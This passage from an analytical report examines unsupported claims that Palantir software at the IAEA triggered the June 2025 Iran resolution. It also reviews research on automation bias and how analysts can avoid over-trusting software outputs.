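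The more serious the consequences for a state, the stronger its claim to see the evidence should be. When the agency only wants to visit a building, asking the state a question may be enough. Before a finding of non-compliance that could lead to sanctions, the state should receive at least the substance of the case against it. Courts have required something similar for individuals. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because the EU had not told him the evidence against him.

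Justifications offer one middle course. Suppose each fact *f* has a secrecy level, with 0 for public and higher numbers for more sensitive material. A justification is as secret as its most secret fact, and the agency can show the state whichever justification is least secret:

level(*c*) = the minimum, over all justifications *J* of *c*, of the highest level(*f*) in *J*

If a conclusion has one justification that needs an informant's report and another that needs only a commercial satellite image and the state's own site map, the agency can present the second. But the state may guess that someone tipped off the agency, because nobody would otherwise have photographed that building. People who see only the image may also believe that it raised the suspicion independently, so the internal record must show that the tip came first.

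The agency could also protect the record without publishing it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. If the agency gave the Board the hash of its full record on the day of an assessment, it could release the record decades later and anyone could confirm that it was unchanged, though not that it was correct.

External auditors with security clearance could check more. They would read the secret files inside the agency, take nothing away, and report publicly how many conclusions they examined, how many links to sources failed and whether any conclusion changed. A partial precedent is the United Nations Ombudsperson, who since 2010 has reviewed requests from people and organisations to be removed from the UN's list of sanctioned al-Qaida supporters, and who can see confidential information if the government that holds it agrees. The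 IAEA already lets outside auditors check its information security, and people from outside its Department of Safeguards periodically audit the department's processes. Letting outside auditors examine the reasoning about a state would be a larger step, because they would need files that few of the agency's own staff can see together.

The choice of auditors would matter as much as their clearance. Iran and Russia would have little reason to trust a panel drawn entirely from Western governments. States can already object to individual inspectors the agency proposes. They could have a similar right over auditors, with a limit on refusals so that no state could block an audit indefinitely. The panel could find a false date or a misapplied rule without the state's help, but the agency would still have to ask the state where the valves went.

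## Checking the claims about Palantir, the IAEA and Iran

Outsiders cannot currently run such an audit on the IAEA's software, so public arguments about it rely on press releases, leaks and guesswork. The best-known argument concerns Palantir, an American data-analysis company that Peter Thiel and his partners built with funding from the Central Intelligence Agency. Palantir calls the data model in its products an ontology. It consists of objects, such as people and places, and the links between them. According to a story circulating since June 2025, a Palantir AI called MOSAIC detected a surge in Iran's uranium that month. The alert supposedly led the IAEA's Board to find Iran in non-compliance on 12 June and so gave Israel its reason to attack the next day.

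Some of the claims have decent evidence, but nobody has published any for the part about June 2025. In the table, "documented" means an organisation with direct knowledge published the claim under its own name. "Reported from unnamed sources" means journalists relied on officials they did not name or documents they did not publish. "Unsupported" means nobody has produced a document or a named witness, though the claim may still be true.

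| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The IAEA modernised its safeguards software between 2015 and 2018 under the name MOSAIC | Documented |
| A Palantir tool did analytical work within MOSAIC in 2018 | Reported from unnamed sources |
| The tool helped the agency plan unscheduled inspections in Iran | Reported from unnamed sources |
| MOSAIC as a whole is a Palantir product | Unsupported, and hard to square with the IAEA's account |
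| MOSAIC flagged a surge of Iranian uranium in June 2025 | Unsupported |
| Its output led to the Board's resolution of 12 June | Unsupported; the Board gave other grounds |
| The agency passed MOSAIC's output to Israel | Unsupported; an Iranian allegation |
| The agency still uses a Palantir tool | Unsupported either way |

### What the IAEA built and what Bloomberg reported

According to the IAEA (2018), its Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology project (MOSAIC) began in 2015, finished in 2018 and cost €41 million. The project's 150 in-house professionals developed more than 20 applications. Abazi and Coyne (2018), both IAEA staff, wrote that these replaced 20-year-old mainframe technology. Staff use the applications to plan inspections, process states' nuclear accounts and manage cameras and seals. Much of this is ordinary office software, which one inspector praised because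 she no longer had to go to the filing room.

Another part of MOSAIC, the Collaborative Analysis Platform, is closer to what the critics describe. It lets staff search many kinds of source together and establish relationships between them, according to a 2017 IAEA document quoted by Kit Klarenberg, a journalist hostile to the agency. If Palantir supplied part of MOSAIC, it was probably this platform. That is an inference, because neither the IAEA's announcement nor the passages Klarenberg quotes mention the company.

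The evidence for Palantir's involvement comes from Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump*, published in May 2018, just before the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Officials familiar with the programme told Bloomberg that Palantir's software was central to the IAEA's system for verifying Iran's compliance. According to IAEA documents cited by Bloomberg, a Palantir tool was at the "analytical core" of the $50 million Mosaic platform, where it turned classified databases into maps of the ties between people, places and material. Bloomberg wrote that Palantir had adapted its predictive-policing software for the inspectors, but did not describe any prediction the tool had made.

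Bloomberg reported that the software helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections, 60 of which had taken place in Iran since 2016. Bloomberg also said that Palantir had some 400 million "digital objects" worldwide available to process, a thirtyfold rise in three years. The IAEA's own figure was 140 million open-source items a year, while Klarenberg quotes Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, as saying that it collected over a million a month. These counts are hard to compare without definitions of an item or an object. None of them measures evidence about Iran, and larger collections also bring more false leads.

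Palantir declined to comment. An IAEA spokesman told Bloomberg that the agency's data-mining programme operated in "a secure environment" and within its "existing legal framework", which neither confirms nor denies a role for the company. Bloomberg's account is probably right, since it relied on officials and documents and the spokesman didn't dispute it, but it is a single article about the situation in 2018.

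The same article quoted Andreas Persbo, who ran Vertic, a London organisation that advises governments on verification. He warned that a false assumption entered without the right qualifier gives a false result: "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real." The rule about Building B would give such a result if its author had left out the word "possible". Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group worried about false data. Israel had just announced that its agents had taken 55,000 files and 183 CDs from Tehran, and he thought that even a small amount of false information could set off unnecessary snap inspections. Both men were describing what could go wrong. Klarenberg later called it "highly probable" that corrupted data had triggered unjustified inspections, but he didn't identify any such inspection.

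### How the story grew

At 2018 exchange rates, $50 million was roughly €41 million, so Bloomberg's figure is evidently the budget for the whole modernisation. Palantir's share is not public. MintPress News nevertheless referred to "Palantir's Mosaic software" when retelling Bloomberg's story. Mona Ali Khalil, a former senior legal officer at the IAEA, wrote in PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* that the agency had contracted Palantir in 2015 to carry out the $50 million project. She may have known of a contract from her time there, but she doesn't cite one, and her account would leave little of the work to the 150 in-house staff.

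The earliest known version of the claim about June 2025 is *The AI That Triggered a War*, which the commentary outlet DD Geopolitics posted on 19 June 2025, six days after Israel's attack. The newsletter writer Rachel Blevins lists the post as a source, alongside the argument of the outlet's co-founder, Sarah Bils. Crooke (2025) quoted the outlet on 20 June in *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War*. In the quoted passage, DD Geopolitics claims that Mosaic's data shaped the IAEA's report of 31 May by flagging anomalies at two Iranian sites, but it cites no document. It also dates the Board's resolution to 6 June, six days too early.

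Crooke, a former British intelligence officer, added that Iran had leaked papers that it claimed showed Rafael Grossi sharing Mosaic's output with Israel. He doesn't quote or identify the papers. He uses the word "reportedly" in the text but states the allegation as fact in the title. By 23 June a website had reposted Crooke's essay under the line "This is the first war sparked by an AI program."

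In *Palantir's Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran*, published after the war resumed in 2026, Byline Times wrote that MOSAIC had flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025. It named no source. The claim may have come from a misreading of the DD Geopolitics passage that Crooke quotes. That passage described Iran's stockpile as growing steadily, and said the *narrative* of an imminent breakthrough had "surged" after the resolution, which it dated to 6 June instead of 12 June. Somebody may have taken "surged" to refer to the uranium and treated the two dates as the start and end of the surge. This is a guess, but it would explain both the word and the odd dates.

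Other details changed too. Crooke turned Bloomberg's 60 inspections into more than 60 suspicious sites, although inspectors can visit one site many times. Klarenberg wrote that there had been at least 60 inspections by the strikes of June 2025, but Bloomberg's count was from seven years earlier. ScheerPost's *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (2025) presents Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, as praising Palantir, but he was praising the inspection regime created by the nuclear deal. An analyst who filed these articles as independent reports would count Bloomberg and DD Geopolitics several times.

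### The agency's evidence in May and June 2025

The IAEA Board requested the 31 May report in November 2024 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). A surge that began on 6 June can't have influenced it.

The agency's figures don't show a surge either. Its quarterly reports list the stock of uranium enriched to 60% as 274.8 kg on 8 February 2025 and 408.6 kg on 17 May, an average rise of about 1.4 kg a day between those dates. The estimate for 13 June, 440.9 kg, implies a rise of about 1.2 kg a day from 17 May. These averages could hide a jump within one week, but only if production in the other weeks was slower than the average.

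The stock was large and growing, and UN News (2025) reported that Grossi raised it with the Board on 9 June. His other complaint, about uranium particles at three undeclared sites, was much older. UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful use of nuclear energy* (2025) names the sites as Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. In his statement, as published by the IAEA, Grossi also called a diplomatic solution the only way forward, which would be odd if the agency's software had just predicted a bomb.

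Robinson's *The IAEA and OPCW*, an essay critical of the agency, quotes the Board's stated grounds on 12 June, which included Iran's failure to cooperate as its agreement required, its "sanitizing" of locations and its failure to explain the particles credibly. Five days later Grossi told CNN that the agency had no evidence of a systematic effort to build a weapon. In UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025), he rejects the idea that the report led to war and says that it contained "nothing fundamentally different" from earlier ones. Klarenberg, who argues the other side, also complained that the report presented no new evidence. If they are right, a sudden alert can't have prompted the report.

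The quotations in Crooke's essay further weaken the claim in his title. He quotes Israeli commentators who attribute the attack to a rare military opportunity, and one of them says the idea of killing Iranian scientists first arose in September 2024. The resolution could still have been a useful pretext, which is closer to what Crooke argues in the essay itself.

The narrower claim that software influenced the May report is harder to dismiss. MOSAIC makes safeguards data available to staff in every office of the department, so somebody almost certainly used it for routine work on the report. A tool that maps connections may also have influenced which documents analysts read and which places inspectors visited, though nobody outside the agency can tell whether it did. Software can't create uranium traces in a swipe sample, but it can affect where inspectors take samples, and a selective search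 can give a one-sided picture even if every finding is true.

### Whether the tool is still in use

Neither organisation has given a clear public answer. In October 2025 Grossi dismissed the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and said that inspectors draw the conclusions, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025). As summarised there, he denied that a platform replaces inspections but did not deny that the agency uses a Palantir tool. An AI wrote the summary, which carries a warning about mistakes, so his exact words need checking against the 37-minute video on the UN's *Press Conference* page, apparently of the same event.

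In January 2025 the IAEA said its safeguards department was "actively exploring" ways to use AI. That would be surprising if the agency had already used AI predictions about Iran for a decade, although it may not count software that maps connections as AI. Palantir appears not to have commented publicly on the June 2025 claim.

### Dependence, conflicts of interest and secrecy

The critics have a stronger case when they question the choice of supplier. France's spy agency replaced Palantir with a French competitor in June 2026. Semafor's *France's spy agency drops Palantir* links this to wider European worry after the US government blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, though it warns that the European alternatives are inferior. The problem is more awkward for the IAEA because it works for governments that are in open conflict with each other. The US government could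 interrupt the IAEA's work by giving an order to an American supplier, and even that possibility gives a state under investigation a reason to object.

An ontology can increase this dependence. If its kinds, links and rules exist only in a vendor's format, the agency would have to rebuild much of its accumulated knowledge to change supplier. A vendor's update may also change how the software merges names, and so alter an assessment without any new evidence. A buyer can reduce both risks by owning the ontology, regularly exporting the whole graph in an open format, and checking that a different reasoner reaches the same conclusions from it. The contract should also let the buyer keep running the installed version if the vendor withdraws.

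Palantir also works for governments that have taken sides. In 2024 it agreed to support Israel's "war-related missions", according to *Palantir AI technologies used in Israeli attacks, say reports* (Akcan, Oran and Karahacioglu, 2026). It supplies the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons (GovCon Wire, *Palantir to Support National Nuclear Security Administration's SAFER Project Under $90M Contract*). Byline Times reported that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, urged strikes on Iran's nuclear sites during the June 2025 war and looked forward to investing in Iran under a new government.

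This gives the agency good reason either to choose a different supplier or to demonstrate to its members that the company can't see or influence safeguards information, though it doesn't show that anyone altered a result or passed on data. So far the agency has told them that MOSAIC protects confidential information in an "autonomous IT environment". Klarenberg's argument about money is weaker. He infers from America's large contributions to the IAEA that Washington paid for all of MOSAIC, but the document he cites lists the regular budget, to which every member contributes, among the project's funding sources.

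Secrecy has hurt the agency as well. As early as 2018, Russia and the Non-Aligned Group were questioning its growing powers and its credibility. Alvira (2026) recounts in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that Iran attacked the agency politically after the 2025 finding and accused Grossi of partiality. Grossi may well be right that inspectors draw the conclusions, but without a published independent audit, outsiders can't check what the software showed the inspectors.

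### Military targeting is a separate matter

Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses to identify and prioritise targets. According to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, Maven helped generate recommendations for hundreds of targets in the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir maintains that commanders make the final decisions. In November 2026 Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council that the United States had used Maven and Anthropic's Claude in strikes on Iran. International Business Times reported in *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) that these specific allegations had not been independently verified.

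The most serious allegation concerns a strike on a school in Minab that killed 123 children. Pentagon investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven contributed to the strike, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, an article on the French site Developpez.com that relays a Bloomberg report. These claims would be relevant to the IAEA only if safeguards data had reached the targeting system, which nobody has publicly shown.

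### The documents that would settle it

- **The contract between the IAEA and Palantir**, with any renewals, would show what the agency bought, when the arrangement ended if it has ended, and whether the company's engineers could reach safeguards data.
- **A list of MOSAIC's applications and their suppliers** would show whether Palantir provided one tool or many.
- **The tool's logs for the first half of 2025** would show which alerts it produced about Iran and who opened them.
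- **The working file for the 31 May report** would let an auditor remove the tool's output and see whether any finding changed.
- **The papers that Iran says it leaked**, complete and with their original file data, would let others check whether they are genuine and whether they mention MOSAIC at all.

The agency could publish the first two without revealing anything about a state, although Palantir might want the prices removed. Auditors would need security clearance to read the logs and the working file. If complete logs contained no alert about uranium between 6 and 12 June, the surge claim would be false. If they contained one, an auditor would still need the agency's messages to Board members to find out whether any member had heard of the alert before voting.

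## Keeping analysts from over-trusting the output

Rafael Grossi's statement that inspectors draw the IAEA's conclusions is reassuring only if the inspectors can tell when their software is wrong. Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice from a machine (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). People also reject good advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An analyst might accept a false alert about a chip factory, never look at a building the software ranked low, or dismiss a true alert because the last nine were false.

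Trusting automation too much or too little can kill people. In 2003 the American Patriot missile system killed three people in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to a habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counts this as algorithm aversion because, by its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew overruled it.

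### An aid that was usually right

The classic experiment on automation bias used a simulated cockpit. Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes 80 students who each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on the map. This is evidently the experiment that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Aviation Today (2000) reported the 1999 study to the industry as a warning about cockpit design.

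Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. They underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed it. A line at the bottom of a screen saying that the software can make mistakes would therefore probably achieve very little.

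Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and cost them about six on the twelve where it failed. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much the failures matter. Let *f* be the share of events on which an aid fails, *g* the gain per ordinary event, *l* the loss per failed event, and *w* how many times more a failed event matters than an ordinary one. The aid is worth having when

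(1 − *f*)*g* > *fwl*

Here *f* is 0.12, *g* is about 0.13 and *l* about 0.52, so the aid was worth having only if *w* was below about 1.8. In nuclear assessment, a single missed programme may matter more than hundreds of routine documents. A more accurate system would raise the limit on *w*, to about 24 if *f* fell to 1% and nothing else changed. But other things would change, because people check an accurate system less.

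### Why people stop checking

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, measured over-trust at Sandia National Laboratories with tasks meant to resemble safeguards work. Participants, most of them ordinary people working online, looked for a letter T among similar shapes while simulated software drew boxes around what it had supposedly found. Without boxes, they were right 79% of the time. Boxes improved their results even when the software was right only half the time, and results kept improving as its accuracy rose towards 95%. But as the software got better, participants answered faster and caught a smaller share of its remaining errors.

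People using the software were worst at noticing targets it had left unmarked, and often missed more than half of them. People working without software had missed about 28% of targets. Unmarked targets are harder to catch because finding them means searching the whole picture, while a box the software has drawn can be checked at a glance. An analyst has the same problem. She can check an alert about a building by opening a photograph, but to find buildings the software missed, she has to examine the rest of the country.

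People are less likely to correct an error if doing so takes effort, even when the error is in plain view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when the correction took extra work. This is a problem for the audit trail, which needs a reason for every override. If an analyst can accept an output with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, she will be less inclined to reject it. The simplest solution is to require a reason for accepting an important output too.

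A heavy workload makes over-trust worse because attention is limited. The students in Skitka's experiment had to operate a joystick while they watched the gauges. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues warn in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that the data relevant to safeguards verification are growing too fast for people to review without algorithms. An office that adopts software for this reason can't then ask its staff to recheck everything by hand. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven targeting system to match a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Much of such a reduction in staff presumably comes from people no longer reading what the software has processed.

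Time pressure has a similar effect, because following advice is usually the quickest way to finish. An analyst with an hour left will probably still confirm that the citations in an alert exist, but she is unlikely to start a new search for an innocent explanation.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that language models' answers come with natural-language explanations that make them seem more credible. Analysts question a polished paragraph from a model less readily than a clumsy one from a junior colleague, even if both rely on the same defector's account. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), a research note in the CIA's journal, Pfaff argues that a busy analyst may accept such text uncritically, and that the model also influences how she frames the problem. The note presents no new data, but the situation it describes will soon be common. In April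 2026 the CIA's deputy director said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments but would not do the thinking for them, as reported in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). However, an analyst who edits a judgment drafted by AI sees the model's answer before forming her own.

### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn studied national-security decisions in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, and did this ten times. After answering, most saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training. A control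 condition had no recommendation.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer in response to the AI an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thin for people with the most background, since only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly.

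Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because half of the recommendations were right. In the practice rounds, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, and it is reasonable to follow one described as extensively tested. The study is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about who defers too much.

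Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring errors. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at easier rounds, in which the correct answer was visible. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. The paper's raw rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower, apparently because they include rounds in which the AI was right.

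The cadets also responded more sensibly to information about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when it had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, which at West Point includes AI, may explain the difference, but accept that they can't prove it. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for the cadets' greater initial skill at the task (they scored 77% in practice, against the public's 52%). But the cadets had also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the public, when chatbots had become familiar.

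The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias. But the figure is not a usable estimate of under-trust, because it appears to include everyone whose first answer already agreed with the correct advice and who had nothing to change.

### Language models and intelligence work

The closest experiment to an analyst's daily work comes from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers, recruited from a master's course in intelligence, half an hour with 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria. The articles contained conflicting accounts of who was responsible, and a third were irrelevant. Fourteen soldiers had a tool based on a language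 model, which answered questions with references, summarised articles and highlighted names. The other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search.

Soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 on average, and those without it 11.5, measured against the answers of seven experienced analysts. The soldiers with the tool also gave probability estimates closer to the experts'. The gains were on questions with short factual answers, and Nitzl and colleagues found no significant improvement on questions that needed an argument about ambiguous evidence. This limits what the result means for nuclear assessment, where an analyst may quickly find out what a company bought and then spend weeks deciding why.

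The experiment doesn't measure over-trust, because the researchers planted no wrong answers. In separate trials of the summaries, they had noticed the model adding knowledge from its training data, but they didn't test whether a soldier would spot such an addition. One of the four authors works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, which is another reason an independent team should repeat the experiment. No published experiment appears to have given working intelligence analysts deliberately wrong output from a language model and counted how often they accepted it.

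Results from other fields are mixed. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people with a language model did better on routine tasks, such as spotting fraudulent emails, but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with advice from an AI. Adding a language model's analysis of the case made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they followed wrong advice. Fluent text may raise trust in general, but not in every task.

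### From ten seconds to ten years

Almost all the participants in these experiments were unlike safeguards analysts. They made quick decisions about simple objects, had no relevant expertise, and risked nothing by being wrong. An analyst has days or weeks, knows the subject and can consult colleagues. Skitka's finding that students followed 65% of wrong alerts therefore does not show that analysts would follow them at the same rate.

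The Sandia group found some direct evidence that expertise helps. They repeated their experiment with photographs of cooling towers and software that was right 80% of the time. Wrong boxes made ordinary participants less accurate than they had been with no software. A small group of nuclear fuel cycle experts did no worse with wrong boxes than with no boxes. But cooling towers are easy for such experts to recognise. Gastelum and colleagues expect that safeguards staff will sometimes have to assess unfamiliar technology, and may then behave more like novices. A former IAEA analyst recalled an office where most of the open-source analysts were social scientists, and this could happen often in such an office.

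Professionals make these errors in their own field too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft. Some later remembered seeing instrument readings that would have confirmed the automation's message, though those readings had never appeared. A log showing that an analyst opened a source is therefore stronger evidence that she checked it than her memory of doing so.

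Slow feedback probably makes over-trust worse in nuclear assessment than in a laboratory. The students in Skitka's experiment encountered twelve failures in a little over an hour and could see each one on the gauges. If an analyst receives two alerts a month and 6% of them are wrong, she will wait more than eight months on average for the first wrong one, and may not learn for years that it was wrong. Until then it looks like a success because nobody has refuted it, so the software can build an excellent reputation on alerts that nobody has confirmed.

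Slow feedback can also cause under-trust. With a realistic base rate, most alerts about hidden programmes will be false, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. The Sandia group recommends setting image software to raise more false alarms and miss fewer targets, because people are better at correcting false alarms. That is good advice for boxes on photographs, which take seconds to dismiss, but alerts about whole countries take days, and the same setting could lead analysts to ignore the system.

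### Which remedies work

The best-supported remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the "cognitive forcing functions" that reduce over-reliance. It also lets reviewers compare the analyst's first estimate with her final one. But the method depends on the quality of the first estimate. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents all answered before seeing the advice, but most were close to guessing and had little reason to defend their answers. A person who has committed to a view may also stick to it when the machine is right.

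Showing the evidence before the conclusion is a weaker version of the same idea, because the analyst can read the evidence without forming a view. It takes little effort and at least keeps a prominent "72%" from influencing how she reads the first document. Direct evidence that it works is lacking. *From Text to Trust* found no significant difference between showing the model's analysis in sequence and showing it all at once, but the experiment did not test hiding the conclusion.

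Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. This makes sense, because a trained user can question an alert but has nothing to question when none appears. Policy still relies heavily on training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel, partly to reduce automation bias. Training for an assessment system should use the system's own past mistakes, such as an analyst's entry of a Russian plant as Temelin's supplier, because general warnings give analysts nothing specific to look for.

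In the same study, teams of two missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Both members of a team had the same aid, so adding a colleague did not add a second source of information. A second team without the tool should do better because its errors would have different causes, but this is an inference, not an experimental result. In some countries, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, which is a partial model for this approach.

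Checking the output with a second language model is much cheaper but less independent. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen models on data with known answers. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push to a different conclusion. An analyst who asks a model to "confirm that this is an enrichment plant" may get the confirmation because she asked for it. Pfaff recommends using several models together with human judgment, and according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, AI makes it more practical to test competing hypotheses, which has always been slow. Both suggestions are reasonable as long as the prompt doesn't reveal the preferred answer and analysts treat agreement between models as much weaker evidence than independent confirmation.

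Planted errors, which testers use to measure a system, can also keep its users alert. Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a bag and then tell the screener. The evidence for copying this is indirect. In the Sandia experiments, people caught a larger share of the errors when errors were common, and a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If one alert in ten is fake, an analyst has a reason to open the sources every time. The system must reveal each fake alert before anyone acts on it, and staff should know that some alerts are fake, or they will feel tricked and lose trust in the true ones as well.

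For a more thorough test, a builder could copy the design of the experiment in *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), where some forecasters got a good assistant and others got one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. An office could run a training exercise with an assistant like the second one and see which analysts notice that every estimate is too high.

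Explanations are the most popular remedy for over-trust, but the least dependable. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A justification with one rule and three facts, each linked to its source, takes minutes to check. A page of persuasive prose about Building B could take longer to check than the original question took to research, and if a language model wrote it, it may not describe how the system reached its answer. Each explanation should therefore be short enough for the analyst to check every sentence.

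None of these studies reports how long the remedies take to use in an office, so the times below are rough planning guesses for a serious alert.

| Remedy | Extra time per alert | Possible cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement first | 20 minutes | The analyst may cling to a poor first estimate |
| Show evidence before the conclusion | None to 10 minutes | Little, if the analyst still sees all the evidence |
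| Train on past errors | A day a year for each person | Analysts may become too suspicious of good alerts |
| Plant errors | The full review time of each plant | A plant that nobody removes becomes false evidence |
| Use a second team without the tool | Half a day or more | The second team may miss what only the software could find |
| Give short, checkable explanations | An hour to open the sources | Facts outside the explanation get less attention |

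### One wrong alert, from arrival to sign-off

Suppose the software counts one defector's story as three independent reports and issues an alert giving a 72% probability that State S is enriching uranium in a guarded building outside its capital. The building is actually a chip factory. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the handling of such mistakes into detecting, understanding and correcting them. A good review has to do all three, because if the analyst only rejects the alert, the software can make the same mistake again.

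1. **Arrival, 20 minutes.** The software shows the analyst the three reports but hides the 72% and the written summary. She estimates 15% and notes two doubts: who first called the building suspicious, and what else it could be. This step could catch the error immediately if she recognises the defector's story in all three reports. It fails if she has already heard the number from a colleague.
2. **Comparison, 10 minutes.** The software reveals its estimate. Before changing either figure she has to write down why they differ. She is tempted to go up to 60%, because the summary is well written and refers to "three sources". The software saves her original 15%, so a reviewer could later ask what new evidence justified the move.
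3. **Tracing, one hour.** She opens the original files. The satellite analyst's note cites the defector, and so does the trade analyst's. Counted once, his story supports a probability of about 9%. She has now detected the double counting, which she could not have done from the summary.
4. **Search without the tool, half a day.** A colleague who hasn't seen the alert receives only the address and the question of what the building is. He finds a local newspaper article about the opening of a chip factory, which the software had ranked too low for anyone to read. If such an article is four times as likely for an ordinary factory as for a disguised enrichment plant, the probability falls to about 2.5%.
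5. **Diagnosis, one hour.** The data manager discovers that the extraction software labels a report "original" whenever it finds no citation in the first paragraph. She corrects the three entries and searches for other alerts that depend on the same fault. Without this step the office would have fixed one conclusion and left the cause in place.
6. **Sign-off, 30 minutes.** A reviewer reads the sources as well as the revised text, sees both of the analyst's estimates, and can refuse to sign. At about 2.5% there is no case even for requesting access to the building. If the analyst had skipped the third and fourth steps, the reviewer would be the last person able to ask how many sources there really were.

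The review takes seven hours per alert. An office with 200 such alerts a year would need 1,400 hours, or most of one analyst's working year. Skipping the search that analysts do without the tool would cut this to 600 hours, but it would also remove the only step designed to find what the software missed. A reasonable compromise is to run that search for every alert that might lead to action against a state and for a random sample of the rest.

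Several checks are better than one only if they don't all miss the same mistakes. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all read only the summary, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the chance that all three miss one could be almost 50%.

### What to count

The obvious measure is how often analysts overturn the software, but on its own it tells a manager very little. Suppose two offices each receive 200 yes-or-no outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and each overturns 21:

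| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overturned | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right outputs overturned | 9 of 180 | 19 of 180 |
| Share of all outputs overturned | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 10.6% |
| Final answers that are right | 91.5% | 81.5% |

*From Text to Trust* defines over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs that they reject. The software alone would have been right 90% of the time. Office A's reviewers improved on that slightly, while Office B's reviewers made the results worse.

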